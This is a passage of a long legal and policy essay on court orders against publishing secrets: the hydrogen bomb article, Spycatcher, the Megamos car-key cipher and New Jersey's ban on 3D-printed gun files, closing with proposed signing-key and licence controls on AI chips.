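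In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, a case about when an internet company is liable for its users' copyright infringement. TorrentFreak wrote that the ruling gives hosts more room to side with developers. The ruling is less certain to help a host that refuses to remove a leaked key, because it concerned infringement, not the trafficking ban.

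## A bomb article, a spy's memoir and a car-key cipher

The companies that sued over DVDs, HD DVDs and games stood to lose money. Governments and a carmaker have also asked courts to suppress information, saying it could spread nuclear weapons, damage an intelligence service or help thieves steal cars. The judges in those cases had stronger reasons to intervene than Kaplan did, but they also had to decide what an order could achieve when some or all of the secret was already available elsewhere.

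### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the US Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. The freelance writer Howard Morland had written it to show that secrecy about nuclear weapons was ineffective and kept citizens out of the debate. Officials replied that publishing it would break the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids disclosing "restricted data" with reason to believe this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The term covers all data on the design of atomic weapons, no matter who worked them out, unless the government has declassified them. The department offered to help rewrite the sensitive passages, but the magazine refused and the government sued.

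The magazine argued that any diligent researcher could find what Morland had found. The government answered that even public facts could become dangerous once someone selected and combined them. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren found that the article contained concepts that were vital to the bomb and not public. He relied partly on the physicist Hans Bethe, who swore that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described.

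Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. He noted that in the late 1930s French physicists overlooked that neutrons released by splitting one atom can split others, and nobody noticed the mistake for about a year. The United States had tested its first hydrogen bomb about 26 years earlier, and still only five countries had one.

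An order against the article would be a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren found that case different because the events in the history were at least three years old and no statute specifically prohibited its disclosure. He compared Morland's article to a wartime report of troop movements, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 a government could suppress. His main reason was the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct a mistaken order against the magazine, but mistakenly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

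Warren weighed a certain loss of speech against the worst possible result of publication, without estimating how likely that result was. His own findings were much more cautious, saying that the article "could" help some countries develop a bomb faster. A very small risk of catastrophe can still justify a restriction, but a judge who never estimates the risk could use the same argument against almost any publication about nuclear physics.

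Others soon showed that they could find similar material. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, recalled in a recording from MPR (1979), a public radio network, that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had spent a week in public libraries and then published an article on thermonuclear weapons. The injunction prevented Knoll from saying whether the article was correct. Scientists quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* wrote that the basic secret took up eleven lines of the manuscript. They thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents.

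On a Sunday in September, the *Madison Press Connection* printed a letter about the bomb by Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress* reports that the Justice Department dropped its cases against *The Progressive* and a student newspaper in Berkeley the next day, but said it might still prosecute someone for violating the court orders. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The appeal ended without a ruling, so no higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning.

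The government dropped its case after a single Wisconsin newspaper published the letter, while the film studios kept suing after hundreds of sites had posted DeCSS. The government was worried about a few foreign states with weapons programmes, and any of them could get the letter by buying one copy of the newspaper. The studios still had a reason to sue because each additional person with DeCSS might copy films.

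### The spy's memoir

Peter Wright, a retired officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, wrote a memoir called *Spycatcher* that accused the service of serious misconduct. He was living in Australia, where the British government sued to stop the book. *The Observer* and *The Guardian* reported some of its allegations in June 1986, and the Attorney General obtained a temporary injunction against both papers the following month. Hansard (1991), Parliament's official record, contains the Attorney General's account of what happened next. *The Sunday Times* printed extracts on 12 July 1987, and the book went on sale in the United States two days later. On 30 July the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still kept the temporary injunctions in force.

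The judges had divided three to two in that ruling, *Attorney General v Guardian Newspapers Ltd (No.1)* (1987). The majority did not want to defeat the government's claim before trial. Lord Bridge, who dissented, thought it was futile and dangerous to keep the British public from reading what people could freely read elsewhere. Travellers were already bringing copies home, and British readers could order the book from American shops.

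In October 1988, after the trial, the Lords refused a permanent injunction in *Attorney General v Observer Ltd*. English law can require a newspaper to keep a secret that it knows someone disclosed in breach of confidence, but only while the information remains confidential. Lord Keith reasoned that hostile intelligence agencies could already read everything in the book, so publishing it in Britain would do no significant further damage. According to Hansard (1988), the Attorney General stressed to Parliament that he had lost only because the book had been published worldwide. The judges also held that intelligence officers owe a lifelong duty of confidentiality, and they would have stopped Wright's book if it had still been secret.

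The Lords treated *The Sunday Times* differently because it had printed its first extract two days before the American edition appeared. It had to hand over the profits from that extract but could publish more of the book in future. A court can therefore make a publisher pay for disclosing a secret even when it is too late to ban further publication. California's judges drew a similar distinction in Bunner's case.

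In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights used the American publication as the dividing line in *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom*. It held by fourteen votes to ten that the temporary injunctions had not violated freedom of expression before 30 July 1987, while the information was still largely confidential, but unanimously found a violation after that date. The government still wanted to protect MI5's reputation and deter other officers from writing memoirs, but the court did not think those aims justified keeping newspapers from reporting on a book that was already on sale. It said prior restraints could be permissible but needed especially careful scrutiny, because even a short delay can make news worthless.

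The deterrence argument resembles Kaplan's reply to the futility objection, that courts should not reward people for spreading a secret before a judge can act. The argument was stronger in one respect in *Spycatcher*, because the government could identify the officers it wanted to deter. But an injunction against British newspapers did not punish Wright, who earned money from the American edition, and the publicity probably helped sell it.

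### The car-key cipher

An immobiliser prevents a car's engine from starting unless a chip in the ignition key proves by radio that it holds the right secret number. Megamos Crypto, a system that many carmakers used, made this check with an unpublished cipher that the French company Thales designed in the mid-1990s. The dispute in *Volkswagen v. Garcia* was over the cipher, not any particular car's secret number.

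Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege, then at Radboud University in the Netherlands, discovered a serious weakness in the cipher in 2012. They told the chip's manufacturer that November and planned to present a paper in August 2013, according to Communications of the ACM (2013), a computing magazine. This gave the manufacturer nine months' notice, longer than the six months researchers usually allow for hardware. But Volkswagen, which had fitted the system to millions of cars, did not hear about the paper until May 2013. It could sue in London because Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham in February.

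The researchers worked out the cipher by studying the software of Tango Programmer, a Bulgarian product that locksmiths and mechanics could use to make replacement car keys. They bought it for €1,000 and did not take a chip apart themselves. The software had been online since 2009, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in Boing Boing's *At VW's request, English court censors Usenix Security presentation on keyless entry* (2013). The researchers thought the software's makers had probably sliced open a chip and examined its circuits under a microscope, which would cost about £50,000.

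Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary injunction on 25 June 2013. An English judge should be very reluctant to stop publication before trial unless the claimant will probably win. The parties argued the case on the basis that reverse-engineering a product bought on the open market is lawful, as an earlier English judge had held. So if the Bulgarian company had sliced a chip, the researchers would have had a good defence. But Birss thought the software's origins were "murky" and that the researchers had made too little effort to investigate them, according to the legal commentary *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013). He concluded that the claimants could probably prove a breach of confidence.

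The cipher could still be confidential after the software had been online for four years, because the software used it without showing it to the user. Extracting it took skilled work, and the paper would have spared everyone else that work. English courts call this relative confidentiality. The Court of Appeal applied this in 2023 to a forklift-like vehicle whose workings a competitor could learn only through detailed inspection, as Kluwer Patent Blog's *It's not over until the confidential annex sings* (2023) explains. One judge added that the degree of confidentiality there was "not high", which would affect how long an injunction should last.

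Birss then weighed academic freedom against what he called "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars", as the Associated Press reported in *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack* (2013). He allowed the researchers to say that they had found the cipher and that it was weak, but not to publish the cipher itself. They withdrew the paper because other researchers could not have checked it without the cipher. Verdult still spoke at the conference but did not describe the flaw.

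The security researcher Ross Anderson objected that the injunction would not stop criminals from doing what they already did. The legal commentary replied that Volkswagen and Thales now knew about the weakness and could fix it. That answer is weaker here than it would be for software that a company can update remotely, because the cipher was built into chips in keys and cars that customers already owned. Replacing it would have been slow and expensive. The owners also had an interest in knowing about the weakness, since they could have bought a steering lock.

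A Dutch court had reached the opposite result in 2008, when the chipmaker NXP tried to stop researchers at the same university from publishing flaws in the Mifare Classic card, used for public transport in the Netherlands and London. The judge held that a democratic society needs to be able to publish scientific results and that the researchers had acted carefully. Communications of the ACM doubted that Volkswagen would have won in the Netherlands. That may be right, but Birss's ruling also depended on doubts about the Bulgarian software, which the Dutch judge did not have to consider.

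The full paper appeared in August 2015 as a late supplement to the 2013 conference proceedings. *Volkswagen hid a car hacking flaw for two years* attributed the release to a legal settlement. According to *Silenced for two years by Volkswagen, car hackers reveal their paper* (Cluley, 2015), Verdult said the researchers had removed only one sentence, which described part of the chip's calculations, and he thought the attack was much harder to recreate without it. If so, cutting that sentence in 2013 might have protected most of Volkswagen's legitimate interest without a two-year delay. The delay may have given manufacturers some time, but the paper's closing note, quoted by the Dutch law firm SOLV (2015), mentions only measures against two attacks on badly configured chips, not a repair of the cipher.

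### Counting the people who could do harm

The three cases show why a judge should consider how many people would misuse the information and do not yet have it, rather than just count copies or readers. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a secret and 990 already know it. Another publisher can help at most the remaining ten, however many ordinary readers it reaches. The judge should also consider how much harm those ten could do, because ten more car thieves may not justify censoring a scientific paper, but ten more countries with hydrogen bombs would be a disaster.

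The effort needed to use a secret affects this number in two ways. A secret that is hard to use is useless to most readers, which favours publication. But the difficulty also means that some capable people will not have worked it out for themselves, so a clear explanation may help them considerably. Warren and Birss both relied on this second effect. *Spycatcher* needed no explanation, since anyone who bought the American edition could read the allegations. DeCSS and the AACS key needed none either. For secrets like these, the first wide publication does most of the damage, and the main question is how easily someone looking for the secret can find another copy.

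An order may still be worthwhile if it delays disclosure. Warren valued every year that a country went without a hydrogen bomb, and Volkswagen could have used a delay to replace vulnerable chips. A delay is worth much less if the owner cannot or will not use it to reduce the harm.

### Publishing what someone else obtained unlawfully

American law gives publishers more protection than Birss gave the Megamos researchers. In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information on a matter of public significance, unless the punishment serves an interest of the highest order. The newspaper had named a teenager accused of murder. Reporters had learned the name from witnesses, police and a prosecutor, and three radio stations had broadcast it before the paper printed it.

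*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the phone-call case on which Bunner relied, extended this protection to information that someone else had obtained illegally. The callers were officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union in a pay dispute, and one talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members' homes. A recording of the illegally intercepted call reached a local activist, who passed it to the radio host Fred Vopper. He broadcast it, although federal law forbade disclosing such calls.

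The government argued that punishing publishers would discourage people from making such recordings. Justice John Paul Stevens answered that the normal way to deter an unlawful act is to punish the person who commits it. He saw little evidence that a ban on publication would deter interceptors, who usually have other motives. His reasoning casts doubt on the claim that courts must restrain republishers to deter people from stealing secrets, though it is less persuasive when the person wants publicity, as some DeCSS posters did.

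The ruling has important limits:

- The publisher must not have taken part in obtaining the information illegally.
- The information must concern a public issue. The Court left private gossip undecided, as well as trade secrets.
- Two of the six justices in the majority joined on narrower grounds. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for them, stressed that the officials had little legitimate interest in keeping a threat of violence private.

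*Bartnicki* would have helped the Megamos researchers in an American court, because a supplier's possible wrongdoing would not automatically have made them liable. But Volkswagen could have replied that the cipher was a trade secret. Morland's article clearly concerned a public issue, and Warren would presumably have called preventing nuclear war an interest of the highest order. *Bartnicki* helps less against the DMCA's trafficking ban, which applies no matter how someone obtained the tool.

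### Volokh's three exceptions

The law professor Eugene Volokh, then at UCLA, proposed a more general rule in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). He used the term for any communication that makes it easier for someone to commit a crime or escape punishment, whatever the speaker intended. Chemistry textbooks, detective novels and papers on security flaws can all fit this description, and most have many more lawful readers than criminal ones. Volokh therefore argued that the First Amendment should generally protect such speech, with three exceptions:

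- A speaker gives the information to particular people, knowing that they are likely to use it for a crime. Telling a burglar how to open a neighbour's safe is an example.
- The speaker publishes information that has almost no lawful use, such as other people's passwords.
- The information could help someone cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

He rejected a test based only on the publisher's intention. The same instructions are equally useful to a criminal whether the publisher meant to help criminals or warn potential victims. Juries would also have to guess at motives, and cautious publishers might keep quiet for fear of a wrong guess. The weakness of his position is that it protects someone who openly hopes that strangers will commit crimes, as long as the information also has lawful uses.

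Volokh also argued that a law aimed at preventing harm is not content-neutral if the harm comes from what readers learn from the speech. Such a law restricts the speech for what it communicates. Newman avoided this problem with DeCSS because a computer could run the program without anyone understanding it. His reasoning would not justify suppressing Morland's article or the Megamos paper, which were dangerous only if people understood them.

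Volokh's rule would probably protect the Megamos paper. Researchers and car owners had lawful uses for it, and car theft, though serious, is not comparable to a nuclear attack. Morland's article might fall within the third exception, but only if it made such an attack more likely, which Warren never established.

A published decryption key is harder to classify. It most resembles a password, so the second exception seems to cover it. But someone could use the AACS key to watch a lawfully bought disc on Linux, which is unlawful only if the DMCA forbids it. If courts count that as a criminal use, Congress can remove a key's First Amendment protection by banning its uses. A leaked password is also much easier to replace than the AACS key, and a published password is harmless once its owner has changed it.

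## Files for 3D-printed guns

Volokh's rule would probably protect computer files for 3D-printed guns, because people in much of the United States may legally make a gun at home for their own use, and a pistol cannot cause the kind of disaster that his third exception covers. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to most of its residents. A publisher challenged the law, but a federal appeals court held in February 2026 that the publisher had not shown that the First Amendment applied. The publisher has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, which is now the leading dispute over functional code.

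A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers by following a digital model. Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, publishes models of guns and gun parts. The best known is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number.

### The State Department's demand

Wilson posted the Liberator files in May 2013, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told his company to remove them until it decided whether the files needed an export licence. Technical data about guns was on the Munitions List and, as with encryption software in the 1990s, posting it online counted as an export. The company took the files down, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

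The department had still not ruled on the files when Defense Distributed sued in Texas on 6 May 2015. Blackman, one of the company's lawyers, gives that date in *Defense Distributed Litigation*, an online index of the court papers. The company sought a preliminary injunction that would let it publish during the case, but the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, refused by two votes to one in September 2016. *Another Setback for 3D Printed Gun Advocate Cody Wilson*, on the trade site 3DPrint.com, summarized the ruling in its headline as national security concerns outweighing free speech.

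The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. It compared the two possible mistakes, much as Warren had with the hydrogen bomb article. The company could still publish later if the judges wrongly refused the injunction, but files posted under a wrongly granted one would stay online permanently, whoever won the case. This argument was reasonable for designs the company had not yet released, but much weaker for the Liberator, which had been on foreign websites for three years. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she considered the department's demand a prior restraint.

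### The settlement and the states' lawsuits

In June 2018 the government changed its position and settled, agreeing to let the company publish and to pay about $40,000 of the company's costs. Several states tried to stop the release. Blackman's index lists filings between 29 and 31 July in cases involving New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Washington. On 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik, in Seattle, blocked the government's part of the settlement.

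Lasnik based his orders on the State Department's failure to follow the procedure for taking items off its list. He also pointed out that export rules did not stop the company from mailing or emailing the files to people in the United States. From August to November, the company mailed USB drives and memory cards with the files to customers who placed orders, according to Judge Krause's ruling in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

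In 2020 the government moved control of most gun exports to the Commerce Department, as it had done with encryption in 1996. Commerce requires a licence to post gun files on the open internet if they are ready to put into a printer or machine tool. Another federal judge in Seattle blocked the change for gun files, but the Ninth Circuit overturned that order in 2021 because courts may not review Munitions List decisions. Federal law still restricts open posting of some gun files, but it does not stop Americans from passing them to each other, which New Jersey's law prohibits.

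### New Jersey's law

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, told Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable gun files for New Jersey residents to use. He threatened to sue under the state's public nuisance and negligence laws, arguing that people could use the files to make untraceable guns and illegal assault weapons. The company had removed the files from its website by 31 July.

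New Jersey passed its law that November. Like section 1201, it deals separately with using a tool and supplying it. One part forbids anyone without a manufacturer's licence to print a gun or gun part. The other forbids distributing to an unlicensed person in the state "digital instructions" that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or gun part. Distribution includes publishing, sharing and displaying, even for free. Either offence is punishable by five to ten years in prison.

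The second part covers only instructions stored and displayed electronically as a digital model. A dimensioned drawing on paper appears lawful, although a skilled person could use it to rebuild the model. Richey upheld a similar distinction between a book and a disk in Karn's case.

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files, had sued Grewal in Texas in July 2018. They later added claims against the new law. The courts then spent years deciding where the case should be heard. A Texas judge dismissed it for lack of jurisdiction over Grewal, the Fifth Circuit reversed, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 29 March 2021, according to its docket for *Gurbir S. Grewal, Attorney General of New Jersey v. Defense Distributed* (2021). The next month the Texas judge sent the claims against Grewal to New Jersey. In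 2022 the Fifth Circuit held, in an opinion by Judge Jones, that the transfer was a mistake. Because the case had already left its territory, the Fifth Circuit could only tell the Texas court to ask for it back, and the New Jersey court refused to return it.

In September 2023, Judge Michael Shipp in New Jersey dismissed the case because the complaint did not describe the files in enough detail for him to tell whether they were expressive. He told the challengers what information he needed and offered them a chance to add it, but they declined and appealed.

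### What the Third Circuit decided

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026. Writing for all three judges, Krause distinguished speech that the First Amendment covers from speech that it protects, as Post had in 2000. She agreed with the other appeals courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that a court cannot assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". Anyone who relies on the First Amendment must show that the particular use of code being restricted communicates ideas. The First Amendment doesn't cover code that has no expressive purpose, use or intent, so the state doesn't have to justify restricting such code as speech.

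This meant rejecting the Sixth Circuit's reasoning in *Junger*, which had compared source code to a musical score. Krause replied that a score has no purely functional use, since playing and composing music are always expressive, while code can make a machine carry out a task that expresses nothing. She also borrowed an argument from Orin Kerr, whose padlock example Newman had considered in Corley's case. Kerr argued that robbing a bank is not speech, even if it is the best way to teach someone how to rob one.

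Krause added that if all code were protected, laws against computer viruses and ransomware would be in danger. That is a poor reason to hold that some code falls outside the First Amendment, because a law against spreading ransomware would easily pass the intermediate scrutiny that *Junger* and *Corley* called for. Her reply about musical scores is better, because a score does differ from a program that nobody reads.

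The challengers also argued that their files were speech simply because they contained information. They cited *Bartnicki*, the case about the intercepted phone call, and *Sorrell*, in which the Supreme Court had described creating and spreading information as speech. Krause noted that the call in *Bartnicki* concerned a public issue and that the Court had considered why someone delivered the recording. She said the Court had decided *Sorrell* on other grounds.

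She thought gun files more closely resembled aeronautical charts. The Ninth Circuit had treated such charts as technical tools, like a compass, and distinguished them from a book about mushrooms, which it considered "pure thought and expression". The comparison is useful up to a point, but the earlier cases concerned whether a publisher must pay for accidents caused by errors. A government ban on accurate charts would raise a different free speech problem.

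Krause then listed what a court should consider when deciding whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code:

- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating through it and with whom, for example a programmer with another person, or a person with a machine;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea, or both; and
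- what it communicates, if anything.

She did not say how much weight each factor has or apply the factors to the gun files, so other courts will have to work out what they mean for a design file or a bare decryption key.

The complaint failed because it showed neither which files the New Jersey law prohibited nor that any prohibited file was expressive. The company's collection included plain text files about federal gun laws, which the state law does not cover, and models in several technical formats. Krause could not tell from the complaint which formats worked with a printer or what they conveyed. The "files concerning" the Liberator, for example, could have described the pistol's history.

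The challengers had alleged that every file expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter", which Krause considered a conclusion without supporting facts. They had also alleged that design files are "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves. This second allegation deserved more attention than it got because it bears directly on how people use the files. But it applied to every design file regardless of its contents, and the challengers made it without identifying any idea that a file communicated.

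Wilson told Courthouse News that the company had described its files and that the ruling was "a purposeful evasion of the question". The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) said that the judges had relied largely on technicalities. On 10 April, the Third Circuit refused a rehearing.

Krause never decided whether the files were expressive, or whether New Jersey's law would survive if they were. A publisher with a more detailed complaint could still win in the same court. Both sides have overstated the decision. Everytown Law, a gun-control group that had filed a brief supporting the state, titled its article *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). Edwards (2026) wrote in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, on the gun-rights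 site Bearing Arms, that the court had held pure code unprotected.

### One file under two tests

A file can describe the surface of a pistol frame as thousands of tiny triangles. Ordinary design software can display the shape for an engineer to rotate and measure. Another program can slice it into layers and generate instructions for printing them in plastic. The person printing the frame needs some skill with the printer but need not understand how the gun works.

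If Newman had applied his reasoning from Corley's case to the file, he would first have asked whether it conveys information people can understand. An engineer can learn the frame's shape and dimensions from it, so the First Amendment would cover it. He would then have asked why New Jersey restricts the file. The law applies because the file can program a printer, so he would probably have called the law content-neutral and used intermediate scrutiny, as he did for DeCSS.

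New Jersey would then have to defend its law. Keeping untraceable guns away from people who could not pass a background check is clearly a substantial interest. The state could add that people may still discuss the design or publish it on paper. The company could answer that the state already forbids unlicensed printing and should punish the people who do it. Newman rejected a similar argument about penalties for users, so New Jersey would probably win under his version of the test. Under the stricter version in *Junger*, the state would also need evidence that the ban reduces the number of printed guns even though people can find the files elsewhere.

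A judge applying Krause's test would first question the publisher. If a designer sends the file to another designer and asks why the frame keeps cracking, the exchange is expressive and the First Amendment probably covers it. If a shop sends the same file to a customer who prints it without studying it, most of Krause's factors suggest that the file is functional. New Jersey might then need only a rational reason for its law, and it clearly has one.

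A public website serves both designers who study the files and ordinary customers. Krause's statement that "purely functional" code is not covered suggests that code might be covered if even a few readers study the design. But she also told courts to look at the particular use that the law burdens, which suggests that they could judge a transfer to a customer separately from a transfer to a designer. Post's test had the same difficulty in 2000. Since 2020 the company has screened visitors before sending them files, and it could in principle ask them why they want the design, which may make the question slightly easier.

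The two tests differ mainly in who must produce evidence first. Newman's requires the publisher to prove little and the state to justify the restriction, while under Krause's a publisher that cannot describe its files and their audience loses before the state has to justify anything. Flores (2026), in *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time*, objected on the challengers' behalf to "file-by-file pleading". Such pleading could be a heavy burden for someone who publishes thousands of files, but it was less of one here because the company knew its own files better than anyone and Shipp had told it what was missing.

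DeCSS would probably have passed Krause's new test because of Corley's news story and Touretzky's evidence, but Corley would still have lost for the reason Newman gave. The test matters more for code that people use without reading.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

The challengers asked the Supreme Court on 10 August 2026 to review the decision. The Court hears most cases only if at least four justices vote to, which is more likely when appeals courts disagree. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree. Under the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger*, a court considers a program's function only after deciding that the First Amendment covers the program, whereas in the Third Circuit its function can prevent coverage.

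They add that the Second Circuit agreed with *Junger* in Corley's case, and that the D.C. Circuit wrote in Green's case in 2022 that every appeals court to consider the issue had treated writing code as speech. The government had conceded that point, so the D.C. Circuit's statement is weaker support than a ruling on a contested question. Two weeks after the Third Circuit's decision, a federal trial judge in Florida called it "persuasive" and used its five-factor test to refuse temporary relief to another challenger, a company called CTRLPew.

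Krause reads *Corley* differently. She points out that Newman thought a programmer's commands to a computer were never protected, and instructions to a program's user only sometimes. This is accurate, and it shows that the Second Circuit did not treat every use of code as speech. But Newman did not require Corley to prove that particular visitors had read DeCSS to learn from it. It was enough that programmers could, so the petition has the better reading on that point.

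Krause openly rejected the reasoning in *Junger*, but that disagreement may not have decided this case. The Sixth Circuit's holding in *Junger* concerned source code, and Krause observed that design files may not fit the categories of source and object code. The petitioners also ask whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", which assumes that the gun files communicate something. Krause said the complaint did not give her enough information to decide whether they do.

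Blackman and Flores reply that more technical detail would not remove the conflict between the courts, and that publishers of unfamiliar technology should not have to supply an expert's explanation before a case has properly begun. They compare the Third Circuit's approach with the law on threats and incitement, where courts accept that words are speech and then ask when the government may punish them. The comparison is a good criticism of the order in which Krause asked her questions, but it doesn't explain why the company declined to describe its files when it had the chance. The justices might prefer to wait for a case with a fuller complaint.

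The petition's other question is whether the New Jersey court had to send the case back to Texas. A ruling on that point could return the dispute to the Fifth Circuit without settling anything about code.

New Jersey told the Court on 18 September that it would not respond. Six days later the Court asked it to respond. Edwards noted that a single justice can prompt such a request, so it does not mean that the Court will take the case. The state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) showed no decision on the petition as of 2 December. If the justices refuse to hear the case, the Third Circuit's test will remain binding in its own states, but the refusal will not mean that the justices agree with the test.

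In public, the state has defended its law mainly on safety grounds. After the Third Circuit ruled, Attorney General Jennifer Davenport wrote that the files offer a way around background checks, so even domestic abusers and people with felony convictions could obtain guns that nobody can trace. That argument would be important under intermediate scrutiny, but it does not resolve the question in the petition, because a file's danger does not determine whether it communicates an idea.

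### Whether the files stayed available

None of the orders removed the Liberator files from the internet. They were already on file-sharing sites when the State Department's letter arrived in 2013. After Lasnik's order in July 2018, other gun-rights groups put copies on a new site called CodeIsFreeSpeech.com. In *Brief of Appellants*, filed in the Third Circuit, Schmutter, Blackman and Flores (2024) said that the earlier publication had put the files permanently in the internet's public domain.

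The restrictions changed how the company itself distributed its files and who could get them from it. It took the files down in 2013, posted them again briefly in 2018 and then switched to mailing them. According to the petition, it also distributed files at a library in Austin. In 2020 it resumed online distribution through encrypted transfers. It screens visitors and refuses people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

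According to the petition, "millions of downloads" followed the releases of 2012–2013 and 2018. The figure comes from the company's own complaint and covers files for gun components as well as the Liberator. It does not show how many different people downloaded the files or how many printed anything. It is good evidence that many copies exist, but not that someone in New Jersey can find a complete and accurate set as easily as someone in Texas.

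New Jersey has a reason to stop the most convenient supplier of gun files from serving its residents even if, as with DeCSS, many copies already exist, because each new person who gets the files might make a gun. How much this helps depends on how many people give up when the company turns them away. Someone determined enough to print and assemble a pistol would probably keep looking, and a friend in another state could download the files and pass them on. That friend would be breaking New Jersey's law, but the state would be unlikely to find out.

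The orders may have mattered more for new designs. The Fifth Circuit was right that a file posted even briefly can stay online permanently, so keeping an unreleased design off the internet could prevent some harm. But the State Department's demand bound only one company. While that company was in court, hobbyists elsewhere kept designing printable guns, and by 2020 they were sharing models far more capable than a single-shot pistol.

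## Signing keys for AI chips

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, but some still get there. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people smuggle computers containing its chips into the country. Researchers have proposed building controls into the chips that would make a smuggled chip stop working or reveal its location. Most of these designs need governance keys, which are secret keys on which a legally required or agreed restriction on an AI chip depends. A leaked governance key could give a foreign military the use of thousands of chips that the law was supposed to keep from it, which is more serious than the sales film studios lost to a leaked DVD key.

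### Firmware, licences and attestation

Manufacturers already commonly sign firmware, the low-level code that starts and runs a chip, so that the chip will reject altered versions. In a published design from the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, the chip's fuses permanently store a short fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key. When the chip starts, it calculates the fingerprint of the public key supplied with the firmware and stops if it does not match the stored one. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, describes signature checks, a block on returning to older firmware and a way to revoke keys. Any restriction that Nvidia added through firmware would therefore be only as secure as the company's signing key.

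An operating licence would let a chip work only for a limited time or do a limited amount of computing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed such licences for data-centre chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). A security module would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where required, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, made a similar proposal that year. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that their system has a licence, a meter that records how much computing the chip has done, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip.

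*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that manufacturers might be able to add to existing chips within a year through a firmware update. The regulator would sign a licence, a small file containing the chip's identification number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last almost six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. The chip would check that the signature was valid and that the identification number matched its own. It would also reject any licence number not higher than the last one it had used, so the owner could not reuse a licence. Once the cycles ran out, the chip would stop until it received another licence. A regulator could therefore disable a smuggled chip without contacting it, by not renewing its licence.

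In attestation, a chip proves its identity or state, such as its firmware version, by sending a report signed with its own private key. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys. O'Gara and colleagues describe how regulators could use attestation to check a chip's location. Servers in known places would each send the chip a fresh message and time its signed reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip through fibre means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers would narrow down the area.

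Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would go further. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposed attaching an open-source processor to each AI chip to monitor its work, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. A developer could then prove to a foreign government that it had kept an agreement, without revealing how it trained its models. The processor would accept new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved them. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering afterwards is enough to verify past work, but enforcing a promise about future work requires one that disables the chip before an attacker can extract its keys.

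### What Congress may require

Companies already use signed firmware and attestation, and Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. But no US law requires operating licences on AI chips, and flexHEG is still a research proposal. In December 2024 CNAS suggested promising manufacturers that chips with approved security features would be exempt from new export restrictions, to encourage them to add those features.

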